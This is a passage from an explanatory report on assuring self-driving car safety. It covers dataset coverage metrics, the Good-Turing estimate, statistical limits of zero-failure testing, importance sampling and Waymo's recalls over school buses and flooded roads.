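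The formula for V may help explain why the two measures disagree. With V at 0.0013 and at most 1.97 million records, χ² would be about 3 for the vertical network's time to closest approach. With 100 bins, the chi-squared test rejects only values above about 123, so it should have accepted this parameter, but the paper reports a rejection. The published numbers fit better if the researchers also divided χ² by the number of bins minus one, and their discussion mentions dividing by the degrees of freedom. Without that extra division, V for the distance to the other aircraft would be about 0.2 ("moderate") instead of 0.02 ("excellent"), and the three parameters in dispute would fail on both measures. A developer who adopts these grades should determine which formula they apply to.

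### How a missing condition can score well

Suppose a developer divides road surfaces into two bins, ice and everything else. Ice should make up 1 record in 100, but the dataset has none. With the floor of 10⁻⁶, the divergence is

D = 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08,

which earns the grade "good". V, by the published formula, is 0.1005, also "good".

| Share of driving in the missing condition | D | Grade |
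| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 20 | 0.49 | Poor |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | Good |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0004 | Excellent |

Leaving a condition out entirely produces a failing divergence only if the condition makes up at least about 5% of driving. The score multiplies each bin's mismatch by the bin's probability, so rare conditions barely affect it, however dangerous they are. The score also depends on the floor. Lowering the floor from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² would raise the score for the missing 1-in-100 condition to 0.22, or "moderate".

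Under Stefani and colleagues' method, the dataset would already have failed the first check because the bin for ice is empty. They also require a separate completeness check afterwards. Anyone who reports the divergence without those checks is using only part of their method.

But a dataset needs only one record in each bin to pass the first check. In a dataset of 2 million records, the developer should expect 20,000 from ice, but a single one would be enough, and the grades for both measures would still be "good" (D = 0.09 and V = 0.10). Stefani and colleagues recognise this limitation and propose calculating a minimum number of records per bin in future work.

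A dataset can also lack a condition even when no bin is empty. Packed snow might have a friction coefficient of 0.2 and ice 0.1. If one bin covers 0.05 to 0.25, records from packed snow fill it even if there are none from ice, where a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 204 m to stop, compared with 102 m on packed snow. Narrower bins would reveal the gap but require more data. The developer should therefore set the boundaries where the car's behaviour changes, instead of dividing the range into equal parts.

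### Checking combinations

The DLR grades cover one parameter at a time, so a dataset can match every target and still lack some combinations of conditions. For example, ice and a low sun could each occur in the targeted 10% of records but never in the same record. This is why EASA's guidance also calls for coverage of pairs of parameters.

Checking a dataset for every full combination of parameter values soon becomes impractical. Ten parameters with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Checking for every pair of values is more manageable. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten parameters, and each choice allows 25 combinations of values, which gives 1,125 pairs. Each record covers 45 of these pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen records can cover them all.

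| What the dataset must contain | Number to cover |
| --- | --- |
| Every value of each parameter | 50 |
| Every pair of values | 1,125 |
| Every set of three values | 15,000 |
| Every full combination | 9,765,625 |

In the earlier example of 43 road signs in different light, weather and degrees of obstruction, checking pairs reduces 16,856 combinations to 1,107.

Covering every pair can still miss a hazard that needs three conditions. Consider Koopman's corner case of ice, a low sun and a pedestrian in the roadway, and suppose a dataset contains four kinds of record:

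| Record | Ice | Low sun | Pedestrian in the roadway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes |

Each pair of the three columns contains all four combinations of yes and no, so the dataset passes a check of pairs, but no record has all three conditions. In record 3, the car sees the pedestrian early enough to allow for the ice. In record 4, it sees the pedestrian late but can stop because the road is dry. Only the missing combination requires the car to deal with ice and a late sighting at the same time.

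Covering every combination of three conditions would solve this, but it needs many more records, and some hazards involve four conditions. Developers can use fewer records by covering all pairs and then adding the larger combinations that the hazard analysis identifies as dangerous. Stefani and colleagues cite a 2023 framework called CACTus, which similarly combines combinatorial testing with expert judgement to produce a manageable set of scenarios. Developers also have to remove impossible combinations, such as falling snow at 30 °C, and should record why they removed each one, because otherwise an assessor cannot tell whether a combination was impossible or just hard to collect.

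The result depends on how finely the developer divides each parameter. With ten values per parameter instead of five, the number of pairs rises from 1,125 to 4,500, so a dataset that was complete with five values may be incomplete with ten. Some researchers avoid this division by measuring how much of the parameter space lies close to a record. Stefani and colleagues describe problems with several such measures. If coverage is measured by drawing a convex hull around all the records, it doesn't rise when new records fall inside the hull. Drawing a sphere around each record can produce a coverage above 100%. Hirschle and colleagues (2024) had more promising results with a measure based on the density of records, which can also show where coverage is low.

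In coverage counts, a combination of conditions counts as present after a single record. One record may be enough to pass an audit, but it is rarely enough to train a network. Any minimum should be a number of separate events, not of near-identical frames from one icy morning.

Stefani and colleagues check representativeness before completeness because filling gaps in the distribution changes the mix of combinations. Adding records cannot remove a combination, so any pair already covered stays covered. Adding rare combinations does change how often each condition occurs, however, so their procedure returns to the representativeness check whenever the completeness check finds a gap.

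### Estimating what nobody has listed

Both kinds of check start from the list of parameters in the ODD, a list that Christensen and colleagues describe as often incomplete. The Good-Turing estimate instead starts from events that have already surprised the system and uses them to estimate how many future surprises will be of a kind nobody has recorded. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

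If a developer has logged n surprises, and N₁ of them are the only example of their kind, then

share of future surprises that will be of a new kind ≈ N₁/n.

If a fleet has logged 50,000 surprises, and 2,000 of them are of kinds seen only once, the estimated chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is 2,000/50,000, or 4%. If the fleet meets a surprise every 1,000 miles, it should expect one of a new kind about every 25,000 miles.

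Suppose the developer has logged n surprises and then logs one more. The last surprise is of a new kind exactly when it is the only one of its kind among all n + 1. If the surprises are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have come last. The chance that the last one is of a new kind is therefore the expected share of all n + 1 surprises that are the only example of their kind. When n is large, N₁/n, the same share among the first n surprises, is a good estimate of this chance.

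The earlier example of a fleet with 10,000 equally common kinds of surprise provides a check. After 200 million miles, the fleet has met 20,000 surprises, and about 2,700 kinds have occurred once. The estimate is 2,700/20,000, or 13.5%. This is correct, because about 1,350 of the 10,000 kinds are still unseen.

The estimate is also useful much earlier. Suppose one fleet faces 100 kinds of surprise and another faces 10,000. After the first million miles, each has met about 100 surprises, so their totals look the same. But about 37 of the first fleet's surprises are the only example of their kind, compared with about 99 of the second's. The estimates are therefore 37% and 99%, and the second developer can conclude that collecting has barely started.

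To use this estimate on driving data, a developer has to decide what counts as a kind of event. Waymo's team sorted 4,021 rare segments into eleven categories. If each category were one kind, presumably none would have only a single example, and the estimate would be zero. If every segment with a different vehicle, street and time of day were its own kind, the estimate would be 100%. Neither figure is useful, so a sensible rule is to put two events in the same kind if a system that had learned to handle one would probably handle the other. This ties the estimate to how well the system generalises. Reviewers should agree on the rule before they start counting, because it is easy to adjust the rule afterwards until the result looks good.

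The assumption of independent draws often fails on roads. Suppose 10,000 of the 50,000 surprises were the same few kinds of skid, all from one blizzard. They increase n but not N₁, so leaving them out raises the estimate from 4% to 5%. Counting each kind once per storm would be a reasonable correction.

The assumption that surprises come from a fixed distribution fails whenever a fleet enters a new city, a new traffic rule takes effect or a new type of vehicle appears. If a developer uses data from Phoenix to estimate how likely the next surprise is to be of a new kind, the estimate applies only to Phoenix. In a city with trams and snow, the true share of surprises that are of a new kind could be several times higher, and the developer will find out only after logging surprises there.

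Like any analysis of triggered recordings, the estimate also leaves out whatever the car fails to log, such as encounters with pedestrians it never detects.

The 4% also doesn't measure severity. The new kinds could be unusual billboards or children on the road. A developer can estimate the risk better by applying the formula to dangerous surprises alone. If 500 of the 50,000 surprises were dangerous, and 150 of those were the only dangerous example of their kind, about 30% of future dangerous surprises would be of a kind that had not been dangerous before. The 4% doesn't reveal this, because ordinary surprises greatly outnumber dangerous ones. This second estimate is less precise because the sample is smaller, and it doesn't identify which kinds of danger are missing.

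### Using separate datasets

A single dataset cannot match real frequencies and also contain plenty of rare cases. Suppose a condition occurs once in 10,000 records, and a developer needs 5,000 examples of it to train a network. A representative dataset would need 50 million records to contain that many. A representative dataset of 1 million records would contain only 100 examples, and the developer would have to increase that to 5,000.

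The DLR measures react to this in opposite ways:

| Examples of the condition in 1 million records | D | V |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0004 (excellent) | 0.01 (excellent) |
| 100 (the real frequency) | 0 (excellent) | 0 (excellent) |
| 5,000 | 0.005 (excellent) | 0.49 (fail) |

V gives a failing grade to the dataset with 5,000 examples because they are 50 times more common than the target allows. It gives an excellent grade to a dataset with one example, which is far too few to learn from. A developer who needed both grades to be acceptable would have a reason to delete the rare cases.

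The way out is to set different requirements for different datasets. Article 10 allows this, because the required characteristics may be met by a combination of datasets. A developer could use three:

| Dataset | Mix of conditions | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Extra rare cases | Enough separate events for each listed condition and dangerous combination |
| Representative test | Real frequencies | Divergence from the target distribution |
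| Rare-case test | A fixed number of events for each rare condition | Coverage of pairs and of dangerous larger combinations |

The developer should report rare-case test results separately for each condition, but can also combine them into an overall error rate by weighting each condition by its frequency in real use. Suppose a detector makes errors on 1% of ordinary records and 20% of icy ones. In a test set with equal numbers of each, its average error rate is 10.5%. If ice makes up 1% of real driving, the expected error rate in use is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 1.2%. The developer should use the 20% rate, rather than this average, to judge whether the car should drive on ice at all.

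Another option is to prescribe a different target for the training data. According to Stefani and colleagues, EASA defines representativeness by the distribution prescribed for the inputs. A developer could prescribe a distribution with extra ice, document the reasons and check the training data against it. An assessor would then need to know that "representative" refers to the prescribed mix, not to real driving, and that the system's probabilities may need correcting for the extra ice.

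The datasets must also be independent of each other. The AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" of the system. If a developer copied the same icy recordings into all three datasets, each might contain enough recordings, but the developer would be testing the network on data it was trained on. Splitting frames from a single motorway crash across the datasets would cause the same problem.

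When real examples are scarce, it is hard to judge whether a dataset is complete. If a developer has only ten recordings of a condition, it may be better to train on simulated versions and keep all ten recordings for testing. Training on eight would leave two for testing, and two successes would be very weak evidence of reliability. The tests should use real recordings because a test on simulated data cannot reveal the simulator's own errors.

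## Testing on events too rare to wait for

Two successful tests are weak evidence because a system that fails half the time has a one-in-four chance of passing both. The same reasoning gives the number of tests a developer needs to support any claim about a failure rate.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a system fails on a share p of trials, and the trials are independent. It passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough trials to bring this probability down to 5%:

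(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 trials without a failure, and 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

"95% confidence" here means that a system with a failure rate of p or higher would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate is below p with 95% probability, which would also depend on what the tester knew beforehand. Even a good system can fail the test, since one with a failure rate of p/10 still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3/p trials.

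*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this formula to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no deadlier than human drivers, a developer would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Showing the same for reported injuries would take only 3.9 million miles without an injury, and for reported crashes 1.6 million miles without a crash.

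Once deaths occur, the required test distances become much longer. The relative error of a rate estimated from x deaths is about 1.96/√x at 95% confidence, so an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human fatality rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. A developer whose cars are 20% safer than human drivers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference.

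Fleets have grown a great deal since then. Waymo reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. Even if those miles had involved no deaths and no software changes, they would show with only 84% confidence that the fleet's death rate is no higher than the 2013 rate. That rate is also a doubtful benchmark for a robotaxi, because it includes motorcycles, heavy trucks and every kind of road.

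### Twenty held-out cases

A developer with 20 test recordings of a rare case can solve the same equation for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%.

If the system handles all 20 recordings correctly, it might still fail in up to 13.9% of such cases. If it fails on one, the limit rises to 21.6%. Both figures assume that the recordings are a random sample of the case, so they don't apply to 20 clips from a single ice storm.

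The result is more useful if the developer knows how often the case occurs. If a car meets it once per 100,000 miles, a failure rate of 13.9% means one failure from this cause per 720,000 miles. Showing the same thing by ordinary driving would take about 2 million miles, because a fleet would need to drive roughly that far to meet the case 20 times. The recordings make that driving unnecessary, but they are evidence about this case only.

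The same recordings would also be valuable for training. If a developer has 100 of them, the possible splits look like this:

| Kept for testing | Left for training | Highest failure rate still possible after no failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 80 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 50 | 5.8% |
| 80 | 20 | 3.7% |

Moving recordings from the training set to the test set gives a tighter bound on the failure rate, but the system may be worse because it has fewer recordings to train on. Even with all 100 recordings in the test set, the developer couldn't rule out a failure rate of 2.9%.

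*Cross-validation* partly solves this problem. The developer divides the 100 recordings into five groups and trains five networks, each on a different set of four groups, then tests each network on the group left out of its training. This produces 100 test results, but they come from five different networks, and the developer will probably install a sixth, trained on all 100 recordings. The sixth is likely to be at least as good, but no unused recordings remain to confirm this.

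Reusing test recordings also makes the results less reliable. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a system on the same 20 cases, and each version really fails 13.9% of the time. Each version has a 5% chance of passing all 20, so if the results were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one version passes. Results on the same recordings are not fully independent, so the true chance would be lower, but choosing the version that passed still makes the 95% claim invalid. If the developer studies the failures and retrains the system to fix them, the recordings have become part of its training, and the next test needs new ones.

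### When the system or the world changes

The formula assumes that every trial tests the same system under the same conditions, and a software update breaks that assumption. The fleet of 100 cars would drive about 22 million miles a year, so with monthly software updates, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. If no one died over that distance, that result by itself would rule out only rates above about 164 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate.

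Discarding all the earlier miles seems excessive if the update only changed how the car displays a map, but keeping them is dangerous if the developer retrained the network that detects pedestrians, because the new network may miss people the old one detected. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, describe one possible argument for keeping them. If a simple safety system without machine learning can stop the car when the main software goes wrong, the overall failure rate may depend mostly on that system, which stays the same. They accept this only as a first approximation, since a new network also changes the mistakes that the safety system has to catch.

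Roads, weather, traffic and the human benchmark also change. According to Kalra and Paddock, the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, while RAND gives 1.12 for 2015. The target could be out of date by the end of a 12.5-year test.

### Using earlier evidence

A Bayesian analysis begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the failure rate based on what the assessor knew before the test, and updates it with the test results. When the test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution for a rate of one in 100 million. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a few statements about the rate and calculates the result for the least favourable prior consistent with them.

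In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an assessor is 90% confident that a car has reached an engineering goal ε, a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate p. The claim to establish is much weaker, namely that the car is no worse than human drivers. The least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at ε and the remaining 10% just above p, where an unacceptable car is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. The odds that the claim is true start at 9 to 1, and n miles without a death multiply them by about e^((p − ε)n). A confidence of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, so

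n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles.

That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance. If the assessor starts with 10% confidence that the goal is met, the same calculation gives 476 million miles. Starting at 50% gives about 273 million, almost the same as the result without a prior. An assessor who starts at 95% doesn't need any test driving.

The whole saving therefore comes from the initial confidence, which deserves as much scrutiny as the mileage. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, verification of the safety systems, and how similar systems performed in service. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the method's conservatism as "relative, not absolute". The method protects against unjustified assumptions about the shape of the prior, but its result is worthless if nobody can justify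 the initial 90% confidence.

After one death, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, while a prior that treats every rate as equally likely requires 1.15 billion. Their assessor also assumes that no car can have a death rate below one per 10¹⁵ miles. The least favourable prior places the good cars at that floor, where a death is almost impossible, so one death counts heavily against the car being good. A lower floor would increase the required distance further.

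The records also need enough detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides when a car must intervene. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. If the log shows one failure but not its type, an assessor can regain 95% confidence in the monitor after enough further successes. But if the log shows that the failure was a false alarm, and the assessor has set a minimum for the total failure rate but not for each type, the least favourable case is that a good monitor never gives false alarms. This monitor then cannot be good, so confidence falls to zero and no number of successes restores it.

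The analysis with less information was therefore more optimistic, even though both were meant to be cautious. An assessor who can justify a minimum rate for each type avoids the collapse. But the type can be hard to establish. If the car brakes and nothing happens, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking.

Conservative methods can also carry evidence across an update. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor has some confidence that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate how far the new version must drive without a death to support the same claim:

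| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

With 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the 90% confidence in the engineering goal applied only to the old version. An assessor who could justify the same 90% confidence in the new version directly would do better to assess it from scratch. More miles from the old version don't always help either. An extremely long record suggests that the old version was almost perfect, which in the least favourable case makes the new one more likely to be worse.

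Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply a similar method to a change of season. The same car drives in the same city, but adverse scenarios make up 14% of driving in autumn and winter and 9% in spring and summer. They take this as grounds for 90% confidence that the car fails no more often in spring and summer. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones, and additional winter scenarios help less and less.

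The 90% confidence figure is still a judgement, because no formula derives it from 14% and 9%. The argument also works only from harder conditions to easier ones, so a developer who tested in summer could not use it to claim anything about winter. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

An assessor can also limit the claim to a shorter period of operation. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) observes that Airbus A320-series aircraft had made over 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might provide about 1,000. No test programme could support a claim about the whole service life, but one could support a claim about the first six months with a few aircraft, especially if verification already gives some confidence that the software has no faults. Experience from those months then supports a claim about the next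 six with a larger fleet. If an assessor initially treats every failure rate as equally likely, 1,000 flights without failure imply a 91% chance that the next 100 will also be free of failure, but only a 0.1% chance that the next million will be.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

Simulators can run far more trials than a fleet, but a one-in-a-million failure still takes many runs to measure. If each run fails with probability p, the number of failures in n ordinary runs averages pn and typically varies by about √(pn), so the relative error is about 1/√(pn). A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or 100 million runs at one failure per million.

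*Importance sampling* reduces this number by making failures more common in the test and then correcting the result:

1. Write down how often each combination of conditions x occurs in real use, as a probability f(x).
2. Choose a second distribution g(x) in which dangerous combinations are more common.
3. Draw n combinations from g and simulate each one.
4. Give each failure the weight f(x)/g(x), and each success a zero.
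5. Average these numbers over all n runs.

A combination that appears 1,000 times as often in the test as in reality counts for a thousandth as much. The expected result is the sum of g(x) × f(x)/g(x) over all combinations that cause a failure, where g(x) is the probability of combination x in the test and f(x) is its probability in reality. The g(x) cancels, which leaves the sum of f(x), the real failure rate.

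Suppose a car fails only when a pedestrian steps out close in front of it on ice, and this happens in one run in a million. The tester chooses g so that it happens in one run in ten, keeping the relative frequencies of its variants the same. Every failure then has the same weight, 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001. In 900 runs, the tester sees about 90 failures and calculates 90 × 0.00001/900, which is one in a million. The relative error is √(0.9/(0.1 × 900)) = 10%, the same as after 100 million ordinary runs.

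Constant weights are an ideal case, because choosing g this well requires knowing exactly which combinations cause failures. If g makes some failures rarer than it should, those failures have large weights. A single failure with a weight of 0.01 would add 0.01/900 to the estimate, which is 11 times the true rate.

### A failure mode that the sampler never visits

Now suppose the car also fails, equally often, when low sun hides a cyclist. Each kind of failure happens once in 2 million runs. The tester knows about the pedestrians on ice and makes them appear in one run in ten, but g never produces the hidden cyclist.

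Each failure now has a weight of 0.000005. About 90 failures in 900 runs give an estimate of one in 2 million, which is half the true rate, yet the reported relative error is still 10%. The 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.6 per million, which excludes the true rate of 1 per million, and more runs would narrow it around 0.5 per million.

Allowing g to produce the cyclist very occasionally makes the estimate correct on average over many tests, but this hardly helps a developer who runs the test once. If the cyclist case appears in one run in a billion, almost every test of 900 runs misses it and gives an estimate of half the true failure rate. About one test in a million includes it, with a weight of 500, and gives an estimate of more than 50%.

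The usual checks don't reveal the problem either. The average of f(x)/g(x) over all runs, including successes, should be close to 1, and it falls short if g leaves out part of the real distribution. Here the missing part accounts for one run in 2 million, so the shortfall is too small to notice. A developer has a better chance of finding the cyclist by starting several searches in different parts of the parameter space, or by asking a separate team to look for failures.

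### Longer tests with more traffic

A scenario with one pedestrian has few parameters, but in a drive through a city, dozens of road users make new choices every second. The weight for the whole drive is the product of the weights for all the choices that the tester altered. Suppose these weights are independent, and each averages 1 while its square averages 1.1. The square of the product then averages 2.6 after ten choices and about 13,800 after 100, so a few drives with very large weights dominate the estimate.

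Liu and Feng cite a result that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables. They say this is why most such tests of self-driving cars cover only short scenes with few moving objects. They proposed combining these tests with deep learning and training only on the critical events. Feng, Liu and colleagues developed this approach in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in Nature in 2023.

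A later paper, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the test environment, which is useful because different cars fail in different ways. Traffic trained to expose one car's late reactions to vehicles cutting in may never create the situation in which another car overlooks a cyclist.

### Finding, targeting and certifying

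*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that combines the search for failures with a guaranteed upper limit on how often they occur. The assurance company DNV took part in the research and explained it for a general audience in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*.

The method starts from a set of conditions that a simplified model predicts to be safe. After each simulation, a statistical model called a Gaussian process updates its estimate of the boundary between success and failure. The method usually selects the next test near that boundary, where the predictions are least certain, but sometimes selects one at random so the search does not settle in one place. The software then draws a simple shape around the region where failures seem likely.

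For the final test, a share α of the runs comes from this region and the rest from the ordinary distribution. This *defensive mixture* keeps every weight at or below W = 1/(1 − α). With α at 0.5, for example, no failure can count more than double. Dietrich and colleagues then calculate an upper limit on the failure rate:

limit = estimate + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)).

V is the variance of the weighted results, and β is the accepted chance that the limit is too low.

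The last term limits how strong a guarantee a given number of runs can provide. With α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, it is about 17/n, so after 900 runs the limit cannot be lower than 1.9%, however well the sampler has found the failures. Reducing this term to one in a million takes about 17 million runs. The earlier estimate needed only 900 runs because it relied on the sampler having found every kind of failure. The guarantee holds even if the sampler missed some, because those can still turn up in the ordinary runs, but finding rare failures this way is slow.

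Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on much more frequent failures. In one test, a car had to brake behind another. They calculated the supposedly safe set with braking of 8 m/s² but tested it with 3 m/s², and the car crashed in about one run in 118. In the other, a drone had to stay within a range of heights, and it failed in about one run in 73. After a million drone runs, the new method gave an upper limit of 1.38% on the failure rate, and ordinary sampling gave 1.43%. The true rate was about 1.37%.

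That improves precision, but it doesn't show how well the method would find one-in-a-million failures. The region learned for the drone also left out some known failures. DNV adds that any guarantee depends on a realistic simulator and the right distribution of ordinary conditions.

### Which claims a test can support

A developer who wants to find faults needs a different test from one who wants to measure how often they matter:

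| Test | Finding failures | Rate for listed conditions | Limit that includes unlisted conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial search in simulation | Good | None, because it does not record how likely each attack is | None |
| Held-out recordings of a rare case | Limited by the number of recordings | Yes, for that case | None |
| Importance sampling | Good near failures already found | Yes, if the simulator and frequencies are right and no failure mode is missing | None |
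| Ordinary driving | Slow | Yes, for common conditions | Yes, about 3/n after n miles without failure |

Conservative Bayesian methods can strengthen the last kind of claim, but only to the extent that the prior evidence also applies to unlisted conditions. Evidence from simulation alone does not apply to those conditions.

Ordinary driving exposes a system to conditions that nobody thought to list, but it takes many miles. Suppose a fleet has driven 10 million miles without a serious failure, which limits the total failure rate to about one per 3.3 million miles. Simulations then show that all the listed conditions together cause less than one failure per billion miles. The limit on the total rate hardly changes, because unlisted conditions could still cause a failure every 3.3 million miles. More simulation of the same list cannot lower that limit, so the developer needs more miles on the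 road or separate evidence that the list leaves out very little.

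## Responding to new conditions in service

Driving on public roads exposes failures that earlier tests missed. The operator then has to recognise the failure, limit where and when the vehicles drive, and arrange human help for them. After that, it has to collect recordings, change the software, test the fix and lift the limit. A limit can take effect within hours, while collecting data and retraining can take months, so it makes sense to impose the limit first.

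Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo responded to repeated failures involving school buses, flooded roads and closed freeway lanes. The most detailed accounts are its recall reports, which US manufacturers must file with NHTSA when they find a safety defect. Waymo owns all its vehicles and can correct a defect by updating their software or restricting their use, so it did not have to return cars to a garage for these recalls. The reports give Waymo's own explanation of each failure, and investigators may reach a different one.

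### School buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around one, as NPR reported in *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a fault caused by a software change rather than by missing data. The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how it predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car yielding to a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Adding images of school buses to the training data would not by itself have corrected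 this. Replaying old school-bus encounters with the new software might have revealed the fault before release.

The first known case occurred on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph, then passed a stopped school bus. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Waymo installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It attributed 12 traffic citations to the fault. But Austin's school district alone had counted 20 by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo had therefore not traced at least eight citations to this fault.

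On 20 November, the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon until it could guarantee they would obey the law. This limit would have been easy to apply because it depends only on the time of day, but it would have stopped service for more than eight hours a day. The district says Waymo refused. Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that the company believed its update had made the cars better than human drivers in this situation.

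The district then helped Waymo collect data in early December by providing a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo said the session covered various light patterns and conditions. Four more violations between 11 December and 12 January brought the district's total to 24, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026).

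Koopman cites this episode as an example of training that failed to fix an edge case. He speculates that the cause may be end-to-end learning, in which one network handles the whole task from sensor data to driving. With this approach, engineers may struggle to find the data that would remove a bad behaviour. The later violations are weak evidence for his explanation. Recordings of lights and stop arms can help a car recognise a bus, but they don't correct a car that recognises the bus and then drives on. Waymo also may not have trained and installed a new version by 12 January.

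The violation on 12 January had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, described the violation in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

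The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The assistant may have had a poor view, answered too quickly or misunderstood the question, and each would need a different remedy. Better recognition might also have made the question unnecessary, so the assistant's error doesn't rule out a gap in the training data.

The district's counts do not show whether the November update helped. The cars committed 20 violations in roughly the first 15 weeks of the school year, or 1.3 a week. At that rate, they would have committed about five more in the six weeks to 12 January, allowing for two weeks of holidays. They committed four, but at an unchanged rate, four or fewer would occur by chance about 38% of the time. The update could also have halved the risk at each bus without lowering the count, if Waymo doubled its driving in Austin over the same period. To distinguish these possibilities, Waymo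 would have to publish how many stopped buses its cars encountered.

The NTSB investigated another violation in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Reuters's *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that 2,895 vehicles were under review and quoted Waymo as saying that it had received no citations since March. The reported lack of citations is better evidence of improvement than the winter counts, because all 519 of Austin's school buses have cameras that record passing vehicles. However, the period includes the summer holidays, and a district without such cameras could miss a violation. NHTSA is also trying to establish what caused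 the incidents after the update, which is not clear from the public record.

### Flooded roads

On 4 April 2026, a crew pulled an empty Waymo car out of high water in San Antonio. On 20 April, floodwater swept another empty car into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WSOC-TV's *Recall alert* (2026).

Koopman included a flooded road among his examples of conditions that training data may lack. But the car in the second incident had detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down and kept going, as Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and concerned this response on higher-speed roads.

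When a car detects water, its software must compare the risk of driving in with the risk of stopping in traffic. Suppose stopping has an expected cost of €500, mainly from the risk of a rear-end collision, and driving into deep water has an expected cost of €50,000. The car should then stop whenever the probability that the water is too deep exceeds 1%. If the software requires a probability of 50%, the car will drive into many floods that it has correctly detected. Lowering the threshold corrects this without any new images. Developers would still need recordings with measured depths to estimate the probability, because muddy water looks much the same from above at 10 cm and at 1 m.

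On the day of the second incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. These limits have to rely on conditions that an operator can check before a car arrives, such as heavy rain and low-lying roads. They therefore exclude many roads that stay dry and may miss a flood caused by a burst water main on a sunny day.

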